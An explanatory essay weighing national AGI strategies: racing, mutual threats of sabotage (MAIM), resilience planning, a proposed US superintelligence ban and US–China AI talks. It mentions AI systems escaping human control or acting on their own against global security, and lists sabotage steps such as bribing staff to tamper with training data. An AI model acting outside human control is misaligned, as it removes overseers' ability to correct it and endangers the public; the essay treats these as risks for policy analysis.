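Racing to AGI makes sense only if coming first is worth a great deal and the winner can control what it builds. Both conditions are doubtful. Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project might slow a race, but they could also start a war. A ban could avoid the dangers of both approaches if states could check that everyone was obeying it, which they can't yet do well. Preparing for a rival's AGI is useful whatever else a government does, though it wouldn't be enough against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

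### Racing to be first

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, also favoured racing.

The best argument for racing is partly about safety. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to make its systems safe. With a 12-month lead, it could test them for six months and still finish first. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. But if China is only two to three months behind, as The Cipher Brief's article claimed, America would lose its lead by testing for six months. The argument also depends on the government being willing to run the tests.

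Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country that races might lose the race, start a war or lose control of AI. War becomes more likely partly because governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A country that feared falling behind might also attack while it still could. The paper gives reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless, though they would hesitate less if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself.

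A race would also leave less time for safety research and make developers more secretive. The least careful developer could then decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one of them would release it would be about 65%.

Even a government that understood these dangers might race. Suppose it rates human extinction as a cost of 100 and losing the race as a cost of *L*. If both countries race, there is a 10% chance that someone loses control of AI and everyone dies, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If the government holds back, its rival can take more care, so the chance of extinction falls to 2%, but the rival wins in every other case. The expected costs are

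racing: 0.10 × 100 + 0.45 × *L*

holding back: 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × *L*

Racing is the better choice once *L* is above about 15. The government would therefore accept a one-in-ten chance of extinction if it thought losing was a sixth as bad as extinction. Both countries would do better if neither raced. I chose these numbers only as an illustration, but the decision depends on *L*, which is why the dispute over decisive advantage matters so much. If nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, as Fearon argues, *L* is much lower.

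In the 1940s, physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times that limit.

It isn't clear that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race, and no public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that people linked to the United States have created almost all of the story that China is racing. If so, the United States could provoke the race it fears. However, a Chinese leader who did want to race would have little reason to announce it.

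By contrast, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that faster development of AGI could make relations between states more stable. AGI might be less prone to the emotions and errors that lead people to miscalculate, and reaching it sooner would shorten the period in which governments have to guess who is ahead. But suppose that period lasts ten years and carries a 2% risk of war each year, for a total risk of about 18%. If racing cut the period to four years but raised the yearly risk to 5%, the total would hardly change. Racing would reduce the risk of war only if it shortened the period by a larger factor than it raised the yearly risk, and this calculation leaves out the risk of losing control of AGI.

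### Threatening sabotage

Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded SCSP. Yet he and his co-authors, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They expect China to see such a project as a threat to its survival, whether the project succeeded or went out of control. They argue that satellites could easily spot the site and that China would respond before the project finished.

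They propose relying on the threat of sabotage instead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack. If a country began a project that might give it sole control of superintelligence, its rivals could respond in stages:

1. They spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. They secretly damage the project, for example by bribing an employee to tamper with the training data.
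3. They openly attack its cooling systems or power supply with malicious software.
4. They bomb the data centres or their power stations.
5. They threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A government that expected this response would have little reason to start the project. The threat requires neither trust nor a treaty, and one capable rival might be able to carry it out alone. Data centres are also hard to protect. Spies and hackers could get into them even deep underground, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building them there would take three to five times as long and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

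But sabotage is a much weaker punishment than nuclear destruction. Suppose a project would gain a country 10 if it succeeded and cost it 1 if rivals stopped it. If rivals have a probability *p* of stopping it in time, the expected gain is

10(1 − *p*) − *p* = 10 − 11*p*

which stays positive until *p* reaches about 91%. Rivals would have to be almost certain of finding and stopping the project. If they could also do damage worth 10 elsewhere, a 48% chance would be enough, but that means threatening the wider conflict that the strategy is supposed to prevent.

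Detection might also come too late. Training is unpredictable, so developers may mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this confusion as useful cover for the saboteur, but attacks that a country never notices can't deter it from trying again. A government might also blame a rival for a failure its own developers caused.

There is also no obvious line that a project must not cross. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but the same data centre could run a chatbot one month and train a superintelligence the next. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, argued in 2025 that the proposal needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence. If rivals set the line too early, they would attack ordinary businesses, and if they set it too late, the project might already be too strong to stop.

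The most serious doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat against a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, but they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. This uncertainty is dangerous because a government could start a project believing its rival was bluffing.

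Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce these risks. Countries could agree in advance what each stage of the response means, and build large data centres away from cities. AI inspectors could check a data centre and report only whether it was breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets. Such inspections would be much better than guessing, but they would require a lot of the cooperation the strategy is meant to do without.

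They don't expect the standoff to last decades. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Sabotage would at best give people more time to deal with that problem.

### Preparing to withstand AGI

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND described five problems that AGI could create for national security in a 2025 paper:

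- A country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon" that gives it a decisive advantage.
- AGI might change what makes countries powerful, for instance by replacing workers.
- People without expertise might use it to make weapons of mass destruction.
- AI systems might act on their own in ways that threaten global security.
- The pursuit of AGI might make the world less stable, even if nobody achieves it.

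Solving one of these problems can make another worse. A government that rushes to build a wonder weapon before its rival does may alarm the rival and neglect the safety of its own AI. Keeping powerful models secret would make it harder for terrorists to use them but would concentrate power among those with access. A good policy therefore can't just aim to be first or to keep AI away from everyone else.

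RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy, from April 2026, puts resilience first. In nuclear planning, a country "rides out" an attack if it can survive a first strike and still respond. For AGI, this would mean making sure that neither a rival's breakthrough nor an AI accident could cripple the country. Hospitals could practise working without their computers, for example, and power companies could keep spare equipment and backup controls.

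Preparing to restore essential services quickly after an attack would make threats less useful. If an attacker could cut off a city's electricity for 30 days, its government might give in to blackmail. If engineers could restore the supply in three days, the attack would cause much less harm and the government would have less reason to give in, even if it couldn't prevent the attack. Such preparations don't depend on guessing who will build AGI or when. They are also less likely to provoke a rival than a secret project or a plan to bomb its data centres.

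Resilience has limits, however. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in biological terrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Rendall and colleagues say more research is needed on whether developers could shift the balance towards defenders by building the right kinds of AI. A country also can't recover from a permanent loss of control as it would from a power cut, because recovery requires people to still be in charge.

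### Agreeing not to build it

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that people should choose not to build AGI or superintelligence. He worries most about systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and prefers powerful tools that lack at least one of these. For instance, a medical system could be very good at designing drugs but unable to run a company or act by itself. He proposes limits on the computing power developers use and stricter liability for dangerous systems.

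On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to release advanced systems. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty".

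Whether the proposed ban would cover AGI depends on its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. The later press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. An AGI that only matched human performance might therefore fall outside the permanent ban, provided it couldn't destroy or disempower humanity.

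The bill has little chance of passing this Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and will expire in January if it doesn't pass. A common objection is that China would keep developing superintelligence while America stopped. The bill would make international agreements a goal of American policy, and Sanders points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union.

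An AGI treaty would be harder to enforce if states expected a decisive advantage from breaking it. In the earlier example of two states that agree to keep human approval for attacks, catching a third of cheats in time was enough. More generally, inspectors need a success rate of at least

(*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

where *T* is the payoff from cheating undetected, *R* the payoff when both sides keep the agreement, and *P* the payoff when both abandon it. If undetected cheating was worth 20 instead of 4, with *R* still 3 and *P* still 1, inspectors would have to catch about 89% of cheats in time. Hendrycks and colleagues add that armies want many of the capabilities a pause would prohibit, such as hacking.

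A limit on computing power is easier to check than a promise about the software in a drone, because training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of chips, which inspectors could look for. But a fixed limit may work only for a time, since Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If the computing power needed to build a given system halved every year, a system that needed 100 times the legal limit today would fall below it in less than seven years.

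Rendall and colleagues think countries could cooperate on safety research even if they can't agree on a ban. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Helping a rival keep control of its AI could likewise be in a country's interest. The comparison isn't perfect, because making an AI system follow orders reliably also makes it more useful to a government that wants to attack someone, whereas a lock on a bomb doesn't make the bomb more powerful.

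### The US–China talks

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided in May 2026 to start government talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China's commerce ministry said the first talks took place that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But the American government described talks planned for November as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

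In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that no written statement from the meeting includes that promise, and that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to decide which actions count as major. Neither appears to have announced that the planned November talks took place. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

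The warning channel could be useful sooner, but it depends on companies telling their governments about incidents. OpenAI waited four weeks after recording the Medicare break-in to tell the Australian operator. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. A government might hesitate to report an incident that revealed a weakness in its own systems.

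Competition limits how far the talks can go. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Trump also opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

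### Protecting citizens from their own government

The strategies differ in which threats they address.

| Strategy | Rival states | AI systems | Abuse of power at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Tries to stay ahead of them | Leaves less time to make them safe | Gives a few officials the most powerful systems |
| Sabotage | Threatens their most dangerous projects | Delays systems that rivals find in time | Gives citizens no protection |
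| Resilience | Limits the damage they can do | Limits the damage from smaller failures | Helps if courts and local governments can work independently |
| A ban | Needs inspections or a treaty | Prevents the most dangerous systems while it lasts | Denies rulers AGI but not existing AI |

Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. A secret government project would make this more likely, because few people outside it could inspect the system for hidden loyalties or see how officials used it. Foreign sabotage would be a poor safeguard, because other countries would have little reason to risk a war over a ruler who used AI only to control his own people.

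A ban also needs someone to enforce it. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the president would choose the head of the new cabinet department, subject to Senate approval. That person could decide which companies' systems to approve and which to investigate. The bill prohibits AI that could overthrow the federal government, but this might not cover AI that helps a president stay in office illegally, because the president already runs that government. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by giving courts and independent inspectors access to the most advanced systems, including the government's own. A pause would give Congress time to do this, while a government in a hurry to beat China would be more likely to treat such checks as a delay.
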